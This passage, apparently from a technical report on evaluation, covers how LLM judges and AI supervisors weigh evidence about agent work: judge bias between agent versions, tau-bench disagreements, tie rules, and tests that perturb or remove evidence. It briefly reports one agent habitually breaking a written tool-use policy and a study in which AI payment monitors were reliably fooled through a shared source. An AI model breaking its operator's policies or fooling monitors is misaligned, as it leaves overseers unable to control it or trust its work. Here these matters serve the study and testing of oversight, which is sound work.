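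Li found the same problem in real data. Across 20 pairs of related agent versions and three judges, the correction increased the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. Even without the correction, the judges declared an improvement in eight comparisons where the tests could not establish one. In one pair, the new version's test pass rate was 0.4 points lower than the old one's, but two judges rated it 8.0 and 9.6 points better.

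A judge can also apply a different standard from the reference. In the simulated shop customer service tasks of the τ-bench benchmark, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, based on the final state of the database. GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude habitually broke this rule, which the database check ignored. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts therefore had some justification, but a developer who used them to find the agent that completed more requests would have chosen the wrong one.

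The alternative is to check a sample of the current versions' work directly. With 80 tasks labelled for both versions, the 95% interval for the difference between the versions was 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the judges' verdicts narrowed it only to 14.2 points, so the verdicts could replace very few of the labels.

### Testing how the supervisor combines evidence

The simplest way to test the combining step is to keep the stored findings and change only the rule. Li did this with four judges' verdicts on the τ-bench conversations, where the judges split two against two in 27% of cases. The panel's estimate of the gap between the two agents in the shop was off by 0.5 points when ties counted as rejections, but 8.3 points too high when they counted as acceptances.

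The strict tie rule worked well here because the judges' biases partly cancelled out. Li tried it only after seeing the main results. On the coding patches, a majority vote of three judges did not remove the bias. An engineer should therefore choose the rule on one set of cases and measure its errors on a different set.

Where evidence comes from may matter more than how many votes are required. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments. In that study, every reliable way of fooling the monitors went through a shared source. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

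Four more tests change one feature of the evidence at a time. For the patch, the correct responses follow from the likelihood ratios. The first three rows start from the original three items, and the last starts from the completed review:

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Exchange the stated error rates of the tests and the reviewer | The probability falls from 0.54 to 0.14 |
| Add a second objection, with a record showing that it copies the first | The probability stays at 0.54 |
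| Shuffle the order of the items | The probability stays at 0.54 |
| Remove the run on the user's empty file | The probability falls from 0.96 to 0.54, and the supervisor escalates instead of accepting |

The first test detects a supervisor that can describe its sources' records but ignores them, as several models did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In the last test, the reviewer's objection regains its original weight, because the supervisor no longer has direct evidence about the crash.

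When testing a supervisor, it is better to remove a specific item of evidence than a random share of the record. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's smaller test, hiding about a quarter of the evidence in a selected block reduced the judges' correct verdicts by 17–24%. Hiding three quarters increased that loss by only 3 to 8 percentage points. Averages like these can't show whether the supervisor noticed that the one deciding item was missing.

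Each test also needs a control in which nothing changes. When Li gave the three judges the same patches again later, they repeated their verdicts only 88–92% of the time. So if shuffling the items changes 10% of a supervisor's verdicts, the order may have had no effect. The engineer should also run the shuffling test on the whole system, because the model that reads and grades the items may be sensitive to their order even if the rule is not.

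Finally, the supervisor should review patches that are known to be faulty, preferably real mistakes by the current worker. The sample has to be fairly large to show that the error rate is low. If the supervisor accepts none of 60 faulty patches, its true rate of accepting them could still be as high as about 5%. The engineer should repeat the measurement whenever the worker, the supervisor's model or the rule changes.
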